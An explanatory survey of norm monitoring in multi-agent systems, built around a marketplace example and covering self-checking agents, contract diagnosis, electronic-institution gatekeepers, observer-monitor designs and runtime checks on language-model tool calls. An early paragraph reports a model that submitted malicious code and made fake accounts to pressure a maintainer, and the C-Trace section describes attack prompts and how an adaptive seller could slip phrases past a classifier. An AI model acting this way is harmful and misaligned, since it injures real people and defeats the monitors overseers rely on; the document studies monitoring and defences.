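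Self-checking involves three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. Seller 12 recognises the norm if it knows that the three-day rule applies to order 7. It predicts its own violation if it works out on Wednesday that the parcel will be late. It reports truthfully if it then tells the buyer or the marketplace. In the late run of order 7, seller 12 told the buyer on Thursday that the parcel had left, although the carrier did not scan it until Monday. N-2APL covers prediction but not reporting, and it leaves the detection of violations to the external organisation. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues later connected N-2APL agents to such an organisation through a shared data store, which holds the state of the environment and the norms and sanctions in force.

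A language model may also recognise that an act is wrong and still do it. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people, although it also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other providers. If a marketplace operator asks a seller agent whether it may request bank transfers, a correct answer therefore suggests that the agent recognises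 the norm but is weak evidence that it will comply.

### A party checking its counterpart

The buyer's agent depends less on seller 12's honesty because it receives some of the evidence directly. The buyer is a natural monitor of the seller's commitment to ship because, as the creditor, it knows what it was promised and is harmed if the seller doesn't ship. To check the shipping norm, it needs the time of payment, the three-day rule, a clock and the rule that a carrier's scan counts as shipping.

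An agent may still lack the fact it needs to tell whether a norm was violated. In both runs of order 7, the buyer has no parcel on Saturday, although in the on-time run the carrier scanned it on Thursday. Without tracking data, the buyer's agent cannot tell a late shipment from an on-time one still in transit. It could check a norm about delivery by itself, because the parcel arrives at the buyer's door.

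The buyer's agent is better placed than the marketplace to detect requests sent by email, because it has the message. It will miss requests to other buyers, and it may not report one that came with an attractive discount. It also sees little of the seller's record. If seller 12 ships one order in five late, a buyer who has placed a single order sees a late rate of either 0% or 100%.

### Finding whose failure broke a contract

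When several agents contribute to an order, the buyer may detect a broken promise without knowing who broke it. In *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions*, Kafalı and Torroni (2012) designed a procedure that lets the agents identify the cause by questioning one another, without a supervising authority. The parties to each contract share its rules, but each agent keeps its own record of events and infers from it which commitments are in force. A missed deadline can therefore result from a misalignment, where the debtor and creditor have different versions of the commitment, or from a misbehaviour, which implies no bad intent, where they agree on the commitment but the debtor failed to deliver or passed the task on with too late a deadline.

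In their example of a book purchase, the seller has to deliver within five days of the bank confirming payment. The seller uses a carrier, which has to deliver within three days of the seller's request.

| Day | Run with a late notice | Run with a late carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer pays | Buyer pays |
| 3 | Bank confirms payment to the buyer only | Bank confirms payment to buyer and seller |
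| 5 | Bank confirms payment to the seller | Seller asks the carrier to deliver |
| 7 | Seller asks the carrier to deliver | |
| 8 | Buyer's deadline passes | Deadline passes for all three agents |
| 9 | Buyer queries the seller | Buyer queries the seller, seller queries the carrier |
| 10 | Carrier delivers | Carrier delivers |

The buyer heard from the bank on day 3 in both runs, so it expects the book by day 8. On day 9 its agent finds the commitment violated and sends the seller a query. An agent that receives a query looks for commitments of its own about the same delivery and responds as follows:

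- If it has none, it reports a misalignment.
- If its own version has a later deadline, is not violated and has not been delegated, it reports a misalignment and returns that version.
- If its own version is violated and it did not delegate the task, it names itself as the cause.
- If it delegated the task with too late a deadline, it reports a misalignment as long as the delegated commitment is still open or has been met. If the delegate has missed even that deadline, the agent names itself.
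- If it delegated the task with a suitable deadline and the delegate failed, it forwards the query to the delegate and passes the answer back.

In the run with a late notice, the seller counts five days from day 5 and gets a deadline of day 10. The carrier, which received its request on day 7, also has until day 10. The seller therefore reports a misalignment and returns the carrier's deadline. The buyer's agent adopts the new date, and the book arrives by then. In the run with a late carrier, the seller agrees that the book was due on day 8. It finds that it gave the carrier the same deadline and forwards the query. The carrier had nobody acting for it, so it names itself as the late party, and the seller passes this answer to the buyer.

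The bank caused the late notice, but the procedure does not involve questioning the bank. The example's contracts set no deadline for notifying the seller, so the bank broke no commitment. This kind of diagnosis can find only failures that a contract covers. To hold its payment service responsible for slow notices, the marketplace has to set the service a deadline for sending them.

The rule on late delegation is also awkward because the buyer can get different answers about the same mistake by the seller, depending on when the buyer asks. Suppose the bank notifies the seller on day 3, but the seller waits until day 6 to call the carrier, which then has until day 9. If the buyer asks on day 9, the carrier is still within its deadline, so the answer is a misalignment and the buyer can only accept the delay or negotiate. If the buyer asks on day 10 and the book is still missing, the answer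 is that the seller misbehaved.

The procedure always ends because each commitment can have only one delegate and no agent examines the same commitment twice. It stops at the first fault it finds along the chain and returns that fault, since Kafalı and Torroni treat later faults as consequences of it. This would not always be fair in the marketplace, because a carrier that loses a parcel for a week is itself at fault, even if the seller handed the parcel over a day late.

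Agents could also prevent some misalignments by sharing events as they happen. Kafalı and Torroni discuss an earlier proposal by Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh that the creditor inform the debtor as soon as a commitment's condition is met. The buyer would forward the bank's confirmation on day 3, and the seller would start counting from the same day. This requires an extra message for every order, whereas diagnosis requires nothing until something goes wrong. The better choice depends on how often orders fail and how much harm a failure does.

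Kafalı and Torroni assume that agents answer honestly and cooperate. They reason that an agent may have caused a failure unintentionally and still want to help, to protect its reputation. A dishonest agent can easily defeat the procedure. If a carrier denies receiving the request, it appears to have no commitment, and the procedure reports a misalignment instead of a misbehaviour. A signed receipt for each request would prevent this, but the seller would have to collect and keep the receipts.

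### A bystander checking others

A rival seller or an uninvolved buyer sees much less of order 7. The payment, the parcel and the emails all pass between other parties, so a bystander would normally miss both a late shipment and a private request for a bank transfer. But a bystander can detect violations that happen in public. If seller 12 advertises five percent off for paying by transfer in a listing, any attentive reader can detect the violation.

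A bystander also needs more background knowledge than a party to the deal. Suppose it learns that a table ordered eight days ago has not left the workshop. This is a violation if the three-day rule applies and the buyer paid at once, but not if the seller makes custom furniture and has ten days, or if the buyer paid yesterday. The buyer's agent knows when it paid and what it ordered, while the bystander has to guess or ask.

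Observers do better in a closed team. Kafalı and Torroni describe work by Meir Kalech and Gal Kaminka on teams in which every agent knows all the behaviours available to its teammates. An observer uses a teammate's actions to infer which behaviour it has selected, and the agents then look for contradictions between their beliefs that would explain a failure of coordination. Agents from different makers lack this knowledge of one another's behaviours. They could try to learn what is normal by watching, but common behaviour is not necessarily permitted.

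A bystander can detect more by becoming a counterpart. A rival seller or a consumer group could place test orders with seller 12, as mystery shoppers do, and its own agent would receive the emails and parcels that any buyer receives. Test orders cost money. A complaint from a rival also needs more checking than one from a customer, because the rival gains if seller 12 loses its account.

### The cost of building monitoring into every agent

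Criado and Such objected to agent monitoring because every agent's programmer has to implement it. Checking even the shipping norm requires a representation of the rule, a log of events, a clock and an interpretation of "shipped". If two hundred firms build agents for the marketplace, they will write up to two hundred versions of this code, and the versions will differ on details such as which time zone determines when Friday ends. When the operator changes the time limit from three days to two, every version needs an update. The monitoring code in other buyers' agents does not protect a buyer whose own agent has none.

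Better tools reduce this effort but don't eliminate it. N-2APL requires a special language, whereas the method of Winikoff and colleagues works on unmodified BDI platforms and needs few changes to existing code when a norm is added. The developer still has to search the agent's plans for the points where the norm matters. Automating that step would require a description of every action's effects, and Winikoff and colleagues are not sure it would be worth the effort. Kafalı and Torroni's diagnosis procedure requires less. The agent must be able to work out the state of its own commitments and do simple set operations, and its builder can choose the monitoring program.

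In return, the parties keep more of their business private. The buyer's agent can check its email for forbidden requests without sharing its inbox with the marketplace. A diagnostic query goes only to agents along the chain of delegation. When the carrier admits fault, the buyer learns who failed without seeing the rest of the seller's contract with the carrier. Some details still leak; for example, in the run with a late notice, the seller's answer revealed the deadline it had agreed with the carrier.

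Local checking also uses evidence that nobody else has. Only the buyer knows whether the box contained the book, and only the seller knows on Wednesday that it will miss Friday's deadline. Local checking also doesn't depend on a single monitor, which might break down or belong to an operator that sells on its own marketplace. These advantages matter little to the marketplace for the shipping norm, because it can decide almost every case from its own records. Programming the agents to check is easier to justify for requests by email.

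## What does shared infrastructure do, and how is it built?

Shared infrastructure can stop a forbidden message before delivery, or it can let the message through, detect the violation and respond. The main designs differ in where they place the check and what information it uses. A single message can illustrate all of them. On Monday evening, when the buyer has placed order 7 but not yet paid, seller 12 sends it a message through the marketplace's gateway, offering five percent off if it pays by bank transfer. This breaks the norm against asking buyers to pay outside the marketplace.

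### Blocking messages at a gatekeeper

AMELI (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) is a platform for running electronic institutions, which are software environments where agents from different makers interact only through prescribed conversations. The designer specifies these conversations in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and AMELI loads them as a file, so the same software can run an auction house or a marketplace.

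Each activity, such as a negotiation, is a scene with its own protocol. The protocol is a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation. Each arc from one stage to the next is labelled with either a message pattern or a time limit, and may also have constraints. For example, a constraint can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer after an auction round.

Every outside agent has a governor, a program that belongs to the platform and is the only part of it the agent can contact. A scene manager runs each scene. The transfer offer takes this path:

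1. Seller 12 gives the offer to its governor, which forwards it to the scene manager.
2. The scene manager compares the offer with the arcs that lead out of the current stage. The protocol allows price quotes and withdrawals at this stage but no requests for outside payment, so no arc matches.
3. The governor informs seller 12 that the message failed. The buyer never receives it.

If seller 12 had quoted an ordinary price, the scene manager would have moved the conversation to its next stage and sent the quote to the buyer's governor for delivery. In an auction market run shown by Esteva and colleagues, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The bid was rejected because it violated a constraint, and BIGWire's governor reported the failure.

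This kind of filter depends on structured messages. A marketplace for language-model agents would probably need a message type for free text, and seller 12 could put its offer there. The scene manager would accept the message whatever it contained, because free text is allowed at that stage.

Governors also keep a list of each agent's pending obligations. For every norm, a governor has a rule that adds an obligation after certain messages. That rule also creates a second rule, which removes the obligation when the message that fulfills it arrives. For example, accepting an offer in an auction creates an obligation to pay, and paying removes it. In the marketplace, the buyer's payment would add shipping order 7 to seller 12's list.

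The governor's rules use only messages that its own agent sent or received, so a parcel scan would have to arrive as a message from the carrier. If the designer accepted the seller's message instead, seller 12's false message on Thursday could clear the obligation in the late run of order 7. The rules also have no deadlines. Alechina and colleagues describe AMELI as a platform on which agents can never violate norms, which is true of its rules about messages. But no gatekeeper can make a seller ship a parcel, and an obligation that seller 12 ignores stays on the list.

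### Detecting and sanctioning in a control cycle

2OPL, a programming language for organisations of agents, lets the designer choose for each norm whether to make violations impossible or to punish them. Its interpreter repeatedly observes the agents' actions, determines their effects, and applies norms and sanctions where necessary.

Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, in *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, spell out such a cycle for a language they call ORWELL. The organisation stores brute facts, which describe the situation, and institutional facts, which are judgements about it. When an agent acts, the organisation applies one effect rule to update the brute facts. It then applies counts-as rules, which derive institutional facts such as violations, until no more of them apply. Finally, it applies every sanction rule whose conditions are met. In simplified notation, the payment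 norm would need three rules:

```
Effect:     {open(O)}  offer_transfer(S,O)  {asked(S,O)}
Counts-as:  {asked(S,O)}      =>  {violation(S,O)}
Sanction:   {violation(S,O)}  =>  {suspended(S)}
```

When seller 12 sends the transfer offer, the effect rule checks that order 7 is open and records that the seller asked for outside payment. The counts-as rule classifies this request as a violation, and the sanction rule suspends the seller in the same cycle. Unlike in AMELI, the buyer still receives the offer and may accept it.

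Dennis and colleagues test the language on a classic puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent sticks to eat. If all five pick up their left stick and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats. To prevent this, odd-numbered agents have to pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent with food loses it if it holds only the wrong stick, and an agent that puts both sticks down after eating gets another helping. The rules depend only on which sticks an agent is holding, so an odd-numbered agent also loses its food if it picks up its sticks in the correct order but puts the right one down again before eating.

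Each cycle in ORWELL starts with an action, so the marketplace would have to treat the clock as another agent that acts at midnight to detect a missed shipping deadline. Later extensions of 2OPL added deadlines.

A language with precisely defined rules also lets the operator test an organisation before opening it. Dennis and colleagues connected ORWELL to a model checker and found an error in their organisation's code that appeared only when the checker also had access to the agents' internals. A marketplace operator cannot inspect other companies' agents, but it can write a few sample sellers and test its rules on those. Dennis and colleagues suggest publishing a sample agent that has passed such a test as a guide for outside developers.

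### Organisational artefacts

MOISE+ is a language for describing an organisation's structure, its goals and its norms. *S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) presented software that puts such a description into effect. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) calls the software's two main components the OrgBox and the OrgManager. Agents send their messages through an OrgBox, and the OrgManager maintains the state of the organisation.

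In S-MOISE+, seller 12 would pass the transfer offer to its OrgBox. The system prevents agents from breaking the organisation's rules, but these rules mostly describe the organisation's state, such as who holds which role. The rules could stop the offer if they barred sellers from contacting buyers at all. A ban on one kind of offer fits this approach less well, because it concerns a particular action.

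The MOISE documentation describes S-MOISE as centralised because the OrgManager handles the whole organisational layer. Later versions divide the organisation among artefacts, which are shared objects that agents can use and observe but that have no goals. Boissier and Hübner's *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* builds on this idea. One artefact might manage a group of agents and another a shared task. JaCaMo combines these organisational artefacts with Jason, a language for programming the agents, and CArtAgO, a platform for artefacts.

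Each organisational artefact runs a small program that contains its norms. *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations (2011)* introduced NPL, a language for writing these programs. Its two main constructs are obligation and regimentation. Suppose the marketplace's artefact for negotiating order 7 has an operation for making offers, and seller 12 calls it with the transfer offer. If the designer has chosen regimentation, the call fails. Otherwise the artefact can accept the offer and create an obligation for a moderator to decide whether to suspend the seller. Obligations are visible properties of the artefact, so the moderator's agent can find its new task there.

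NPL expresses a sanction as an obligation on another agent to impose it. This lets the moderator use judgement, and it might excuse a new seller that misunderstood the rules, but the marketplace then has to monitor the moderator too.

An artefact can also record agents' reputations. *Instrumenting Multi-Agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes* (Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier, 2009) proposes one that rates agents on whether they obey norms, how proactive they are and how much they contribute to shared tasks. Alechina and colleagues found it unclear how such a reputation would work as a sanction. In the marketplace, a low rating would hurt seller 12 only if buyers consulted it. Combining obedience and helpfulness in one rating could also hide violations, since a seller that answers every question promptly might keep a good rating while asking for bank transfers.

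### Trusted observers and a separate monitor

*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues) separates three jobs that the organisation does by itself in 2OPL. Observers report facts, monitors compare the reports with norms, and managers impose sanctions. The design treats the agents as black boxes and relies on what the observers report. It was first published in 2009 and extended in 2015.

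In this design the gateway delivers the transfer offer to the buyer and, as an observer, reports it to the monitor. The monitor marks the payment norm for order 7 as violated and notifies the manager, which starts the suspension procedure. If the offer is in free text, the gateway cannot detect that it asks for outside payment. The agents could then appoint a text classifier as another observer, since Modgil and colleagues allow websites, people, banks and automated reasoners as observers.

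The monitor represents each norm as a transition network with five states: abstract, activated, not violated, violated and expired. When a payment arrives, the monitor copies the network and fills in the order number, the seller and the time. Every arc names both the report that opens it and the observer that has to make the report. For the shipping norm, the main arcs would be:

| From | To | What must be true | Who reports it |
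|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Activated | The buyer has paid | Payment service |
| Activated | Not violated | The deadline is still ahead | Clock |
| Not violated | Violated | The deadline has passed without a scan | Clock and carrier |
| Not violated | Expired | The carrier has scanned the parcel, the buyer has cancelled, or the deadline has passed | Carrier, gateway or clock |
| Violated | Expired | The deadline has passed | Clock |

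In the on-time run, Tuesday's payment activates the norm, which moves straight to "not violated" because the deadline has not passed. Thursday's scan moves the norm to "expired", and the monitor reports the obligation as fulfilled because the norm was in "not violated" when it expired. In the late run, seller 12's false message on Thursday changes nothing because no arc accepts the seller as an observer.

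When Friday's deadline passes in the late run, the arcs to "violated" and "expired" open at once. The monitor has to test the arc to "violated" first. Otherwise the norm would expire from "not violated" and count as fulfilled. Modgil and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic warden who must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving an illegally parked car. A warden who leaves without doing either violates the obligation at the moment it ends.

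If the buyer cancels on Wednesday, the norm also expires from the "not violated" state, so the monitor reports it as fulfilled even though seller 12 shipped nothing. The monitor can include the label of the arc it followed to explain the result, so the payment service should check that the label names a scan before it releases the money.

The networks can also represent norms that an agent must follow continuously. Modgil and colleagues use the example of driving on the left, a norm whose status switches between violated and not violated as the car changes sides. The marketplace could monitor a requirement to maintain a verified bank account in the same way.

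Arc labels give only a rudimentary explanation. They could show that nobody scanned the parcel by Friday, but not that the seller had run out of boxes. Modgil and colleagues propose adding networks for relevant events that no norm covers, such as the delivery of supplies. They also propose "danger states", which would let the monitor warn an agent before a likely violation.

A prototype applied the mechanism to an aircraft maintenance contract, which gave a repair site seven days to fix an engine and barred it from ordering parts from a particular manufacturer. The prototype compressed each day into a minute and covered four scenarios: a repair on time, a late repair, a forbidden order and a permitted one. These scenarios showed that the mechanism works on a single contract, but they didn't test it under heavy traffic or with dishonest observers.

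### Agreement and trust

Modgil and colleagues require participants to agree on what counts as keeping or breaking each norm and on whom they trust to report it. To show why, they describe a company whose finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If a message from the finance department counts as proof of payment, the department can send the message without paying and avoid the sanction. If the supplier decides whether payment was made, it can fail to report the money and have the finance department punished unfairly. A trusted bank that reports the deposit prevents both abuses.

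Modgil and colleagues' own prototype has the first of these weaknesses. It counts the repair site's message that it has fixed the engine as fulfilment, so the site can escape the sanction by lying. They point this out and call the choice "unwise". The marketplace relies on the carrier's scan instead, which avoids the problem as long as the carrier has no reason to help the seller.

An explicit, recorded agreement also makes it harder for participants to dispute a sanction afterwards. The marketplace would probably write the terms itself and require every agent to accept them on joining. Seller 12 would have agreed to trust the marketplace's payment service the way people agree to a website's terms. Such an agreement settles which evidence counts, but it gives the seller little reason to believe the evidence will be accurate.

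Modgil and colleagues suggest applying norms to the observers and monitors too. In their example, an agent dealing with eBay would have more reason to trust reports from PayPal, which eBay then owned, if PayPal faced sanctions for misreporting. The marketplace could similarly promise sellers compensation whenever its payment service reports a payment late. Someone independent of the marketplace would have to check that it kept this promise.

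### One monitor or several

Modgil and colleagues found that most earlier work on monitoring contracts favoured a single trusted intermediary. Henrique Lopes Cardoso and Eugénio Oliveira, for example, assigned monitoring to the institution. Its rules determine whether an agent has met its obligations, which may apply to every member, to one group or only to the parties to a contract.

Other designs divide the work. MaNEA, an architecture for the Magentix2 agent platform, divides it by task. Norm managers detect when a norm begins to apply to an agent, and norm enforcers check whether the agent complies. Dorian Gaertner and colleagues divide it by activity and pass obligations between activities when an action in one has consequences in another. AMELI also divides the work, with a manager for each scene and a governor for each agent, but a single institution manager admits new agents and creates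 scenes.

The table compares one monitor for the whole marketplace with a separate monitor for each order.

| | One monitor | A monitor for each order |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Grows with all traffic | Can be spread over many machines |
| Failure | Affects every order | Affects one order |
| Privacy | One program holds all records | Each program holds the records of one order |
| Consistency | One copy of the norms and one record per seller | Monitors must coordinate updates and combine records |

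The load depends on what the monitor has to check. Comparing a parcel scan with a deadline takes very little computation, so one machine could handle many orders. Deciding whether a sentence asks for outside payment may require a language model, which is much slower. But the marketplace can run many copies of the model and send their results to a single monitor, so heavy traffic does not by itself rule out a central design.

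A failure matters more when the infrastructure blocks messages than when it only checks them. If AMELI's scene manager stops, the agents in that scene can no longer talk to each other. If the kind of monitor described by Modgil and colleagues stops, trading can continue, and the marketplace can still reach its verdicts later if the observers have kept their reports.

Dividing the work by norm may be better for privacy. The shipping monitor needs the order number, the payment time, the carrier's scan and any cancellation, but not the messages between buyer and seller. The payment monitor needs those messages but not the buyer's address. Modgil and colleagues represent each norm independently, which makes this division easy.

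Consistency is the main argument for a central monitor. Suppose the marketplace suspends sellers after their third request for outside payment, and seller 12 makes one request in each of twenty orders. If each order had a separate monitor, every monitor would record a first offence. The monitors need a shared count to apply the rule, and they need still more coordination if they have to pool observations to judge a single event. Their clocks also need to be synchronized, because a monitor whose clock runs two minutes fast would record a parcel scanned just before Friday's midnight deadline as late.

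The marketplace could therefore keep one central record of verdicts for each seller and distribute the monitors that produce them. The record would contain much less personal information than the underlying messages. It would still be a single point of failure for suspensions, but monitors could still judge individual orders during an outage.

### Runtime checks on tool calls

As late as 2018, many of the field's best-known platforms assumed a monitor existed without providing an implementation, or even a well-defined logic for one. AMELI is a partial exception. Its scene managers check every message and its governors track obligations, but it has no procedure for a missed deadline. The prototype by Modgil and colleagues handles missed deadlines, but only in a small demonstration.

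More recent implementations monitor agents built on language models. These agents act by calling tools, which are functions that send an email or issue a refund, for example. A program between the model and its tools can inspect each call before it takes effect. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built such a program, called C-Trace, to check four principles of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR:

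- An agent needs prior consent to use personal data for a purpose that requires it, such as marketing.
- It may use data only for purposes the policy declares.
- It may include only the kinds of data that a purpose requires.
- It may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its erasure.

C-Trace records user messages, the agent's replies, tool calls and their results, consents and erasure requests as a sequence of events. It labels each event with the kinds of data it contains and the purposes it serves, then checks each new event against the rules and the session's history. C-Trace lets acceptable events through. If an event is forbidden, C-Trace either blocks it or removes the offending data and checks the event again. It removes blocked events from the history the agent works with but keeps them in a separate audit log.

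The history matters because the same tool call can be legal in one conversation and illegal in another. If a user writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," C-Trace does not treat this as consent, because only the application's own consent form can create a consent event. Modgil and colleagues guard against false claims similarly, by naming the observer whose report counts.

Suppose seller 12 ran on a language model with a similar program. The model would call its messaging tool to send the transfer offer, and the program would label the text as a request for outside payment. It would find order 7 still open, block the call and log it. Like AMELI, the program keeps the offer from reaching the buyer, but it can also check free text if its labels are accurate.

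Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline assistant, a medical assistant and a bank's assistant for new customers. All four used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions to carry out requests without refusing. Each agent faced 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations. Half came from a program that reworded a few initial requests, and half began with published prompts for attacking language models. The table shows the percentage of dialogues in which the shopping assistant committed a violation, first for the reworded requests and then for the published prompts. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in individual messages.

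| Violation | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing without consent | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 40 / 78 | 20 / 78 | 0 / 0 |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 80 / 100 | 24 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Disclosure after erasure | 4 / 96 | 4 / 96 | 0 / 0 |

Presidio did well against unnecessary data collection, which is often visible in a single message, but it stopped almost none of the violations that depended on earlier consent or erasure. C-Trace blocked every violation on all four agents and raised no false alarms in 100 harmless dialogues per agent.

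The zeros assume that C-Trace labels every event correctly, in which case it detects every violation by construction. Kahani and colleagues therefore also removed labels at random. When each label had a 10 percent chance of being removed, up to 12 percent of violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of violation. At 50 percent, up to 60 percent did. Adding incorrect labels at a rate of 10 percent caused false alarms in up to 16 percent of harmless dialogues.

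Random errors may be easier to handle than the errors an attacker would exploit. If seller 12 discovers that the classifier misses the phrase "settle up directly", it can use that phrase in every offer. Kahani and colleagues leave the problem of attackers that adapt to the monitor to future work. They recommend using a labelling program that misses very little and blocking events when the label is uncertain.

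The meaning of a rule can be uncertain too. Kahani and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents, the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 violations that their test procedure had found. It agreed that 88 percent were violations, but only 71 percent of those about consent. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when a support channel needs consent for a new use. A monitor applies one interpretation consistently, but the marketplace has to choose it.

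Checking the rules added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. Kahani and colleagues also wrote the same policy in two established rule languages, so an auditor could check a stored record with independent software. The versions gave matching results on all 400 records in one comparison and all 720 in the other.

C-Trace runs inside a single agent's software, and a marketplace cannot install it in agents that belong to other companies. The marketplace could put a similar check on its own tools, such as those for listing goods or messaging buyers, since every seller has to use them. It would then see each tool call but not the conversation that led to it. It could enforce the payment norm on messages sent through the gateway, but it would not know whether a seller's agent had its owner's consent to share data.

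### Logs, identifiers and late detection

A check on one session misses patterns that span several. To detect them, the marketplace needs a shared log in which every entry identifies the agent responsible. An account name is not enough if seller 12 can return as seller 340 after a suspension. Linking each account to a verified company or bank account would make it harder to return under a new name. If a company runs several agents, the log also has to show which one acted, so that the marketplace can suspend the faulty agent without suspending the whole company.

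A log helps only if a person or program checks it against the norms in time. If the marketplace logged every message but reviewed the log only every two months, many buyers could accept seller 12's offer before anyone detected the violation.

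## What can be done when a monitor sees only part of what happens?

A log contains only what some observer reported. The marketplace's log for order 7 is the same whether or not seller 12 emails the buyer to ask for a bank transfer. A monitor is partial if it cannot tell some traces apart. If it cannot distinguish a trace that complies with a norm from one that violates it, its reports alone cannot establish whether a violation occurred.

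This differs from the "undecided" verdict that an LTL monitor gives on Wednesday, before seller 12 has shipped. That verdict is open because the deadline hasn't passed, and it will be settled by Saturday. A monitor that missed an email on Monday may never have the information it needs to reach a verdict.

### Traces that look the same

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a monitor as a function m that maps each possible trace r to m(r), the set of traces consistent with what the monitor observes. The monitor reports a violation if every trace in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance if every trace keeps it. If some traces break the norm and others keep it, the monitor reports neither.

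The table shows five monitors and how Bulling and colleagues' definitions classify them, given the payment norm and three possible traces of order 7. In trace A, nobody asks for outside payment. In trace B, seller 12 asks through the gateway, and in trace C it asks by email.

| Monitor | m(A) | m(B) | m(C) | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all messages, including email | {A} | {B} | {C} | Ideal |
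| Reads gateway messages only | {A, C} | {B} | {A, C} | Correct and consistent, not ideal |
| Reads gateway messages and receives a complaint about every emailed request, but infers nothing from the absence of complaints | {A, C} | {B} | {C} | Correct, not consistent |
| Misclassifies a harmless message as a request | {B} | {B} | {C} | Not correct |
| Uses two logs that contradict each other in trace B | {A} | ∅ | {C} | Broken |

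An ideal monitor always narrows the possibilities down to the actual trace. A correct monitor never rules out the actual trace, though it may leave others open. In a consistent monitor, any two traces that appear together in some m(r) are indistinguishable. The monitor that receives complaints is not consistent, because it leaves C open when A occurs but rules out A when C occurs. If buyers complain about every emailed request, the absence of a complaint is also evidence, and a monitor that used it would be ideal.

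A broken monitor receives reports that fit no possible trace, which leaves its set of possible traces empty. Any statement is trivially true of all members of an empty set, so under these definitions the broken monitor in the table would report both a violation and compliance in trace B. A practical implementation should treat an empty set as a sign that an observer has failed.

A monitor is sound for a particular norm if it reports only real violations, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it does both. The gateway monitor is sound for the payment norm but incomplete, because it misses trace C. The misclassifying monitor is unsound, because it wrongly reports seller 12 in trace A. Every correct monitor is sound, because the actual trace is always in m(r), so if all the traces in m(r) break the norm, the actual one does too.

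A monitor can be sufficient without being ideal. If it could not tell B from C but could tell both from A, it would detect every violation of the payment norm, even though it could not determine which channel the seller used.

### Combining monitors

Two partial monitors may be sufficient together. Bulling and colleagues combine them by taking the traces that both leave open:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

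One of their examples has four traces and two monitors that each observe one fact. It fits a marketplace rule that a seller whose parcel is lost must send a refund or a replacement, but not both. Suppose one monitor observes only refunds and the other only replacements.

| What the seller sends | Left open by the refund monitor | Left open by the replacement monitor | Left open by both |
|---|---|---|---|
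| Refund only (norm kept) | Refund only, both | Refund only, neither | Refund only |
| Replacement only (norm kept) | Replacement only, neither | Replacement only, both | Replacement only |
| Both (norm broken) | Refund only, both | Replacement only, both | Both |
| Neither (norm broken) | Replacement only, neither | Refund only, neither | Neither |

Each monitor's observations are always consistent with both a trace that keeps the norm and one that breaks it, so neither monitor would ever report anything on its own, but the two combined are ideal.

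Each monitor can also cover a different way of breaking a norm. In another example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right must go first if both are waiting, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. Every violation includes one of three moves: the left car enters while the right car waits, the left car enters while the right car is already there, or both enter at once. Bulling and colleagues assign a separate monitor to each move. None of the three monitors is complete, but their combination is sufficient.

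A combination of n monitors that each check one yes-or-no property of a trace can separate traces into up to 2ⁿ groups, so ten monitors can distinguish up to 1,024 groups. Checking whether a given combination is sufficient for a norm is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether a set of monitors contains a sufficient combination. Like model checking, both tests need a model of every trace that could occur, but for a single norm an operator can write a coarse model, like traces A, B and C above.

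If no monitor can tell A from C, combining monitors does not help, and the marketplace needs a new observer. The buyer's agent is the obvious candidate. Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose rewarding agents for monitoring.

An incorrect monitor can also make a combination of monitors fail. When trace A occurs, the gateway monitor narrows the possibilities to {A, C} and the misclassifying monitor narrows them to {B}. These sets have no trace in common, so the combination is broken, which exposes the error. But if the misclassifying monitor were combined with one that left both A and B possible, only B would remain, and the marketplace would penalise an innocent seller. Adding monitors therefore reduces missed violations only if each one is correct. Bulling and colleagues leave the use of their framework for finding faulty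 monitors to future work.

### Sharing observations over a network

Combining monitors in this way ignores the time that reports take to travel between them. In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer study a network in which each monitor observes some facts directly, has its own norms to check and is linked to certain other monitors. Every monitor forwards what it observes or receives to its neighbours, and a report crosses one link per time step. The number of steps a fact takes to reach a monitor is therefore the length of the shortest path from a monitor that observes it directly, and the fact never arrives if there is no such path.

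In their example, a vehicle in a motorway's priority lane must leave the lane or have a permit before traffic becomes heavy. One monitor observes the lane, one the traffic density and one the permits, and the density monitor is linked to the other two. At step 0, a car is in the lane without a permit. At step 1, traffic becomes heavy, so the car is in violation. At step 2, the car obtains a permit.

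| | Lane monitor | Density monitor | Permit monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for lane reports | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delay for density reports | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delay for permit reports | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Step at which it would detect the violation | 3 | 2 | 3 |

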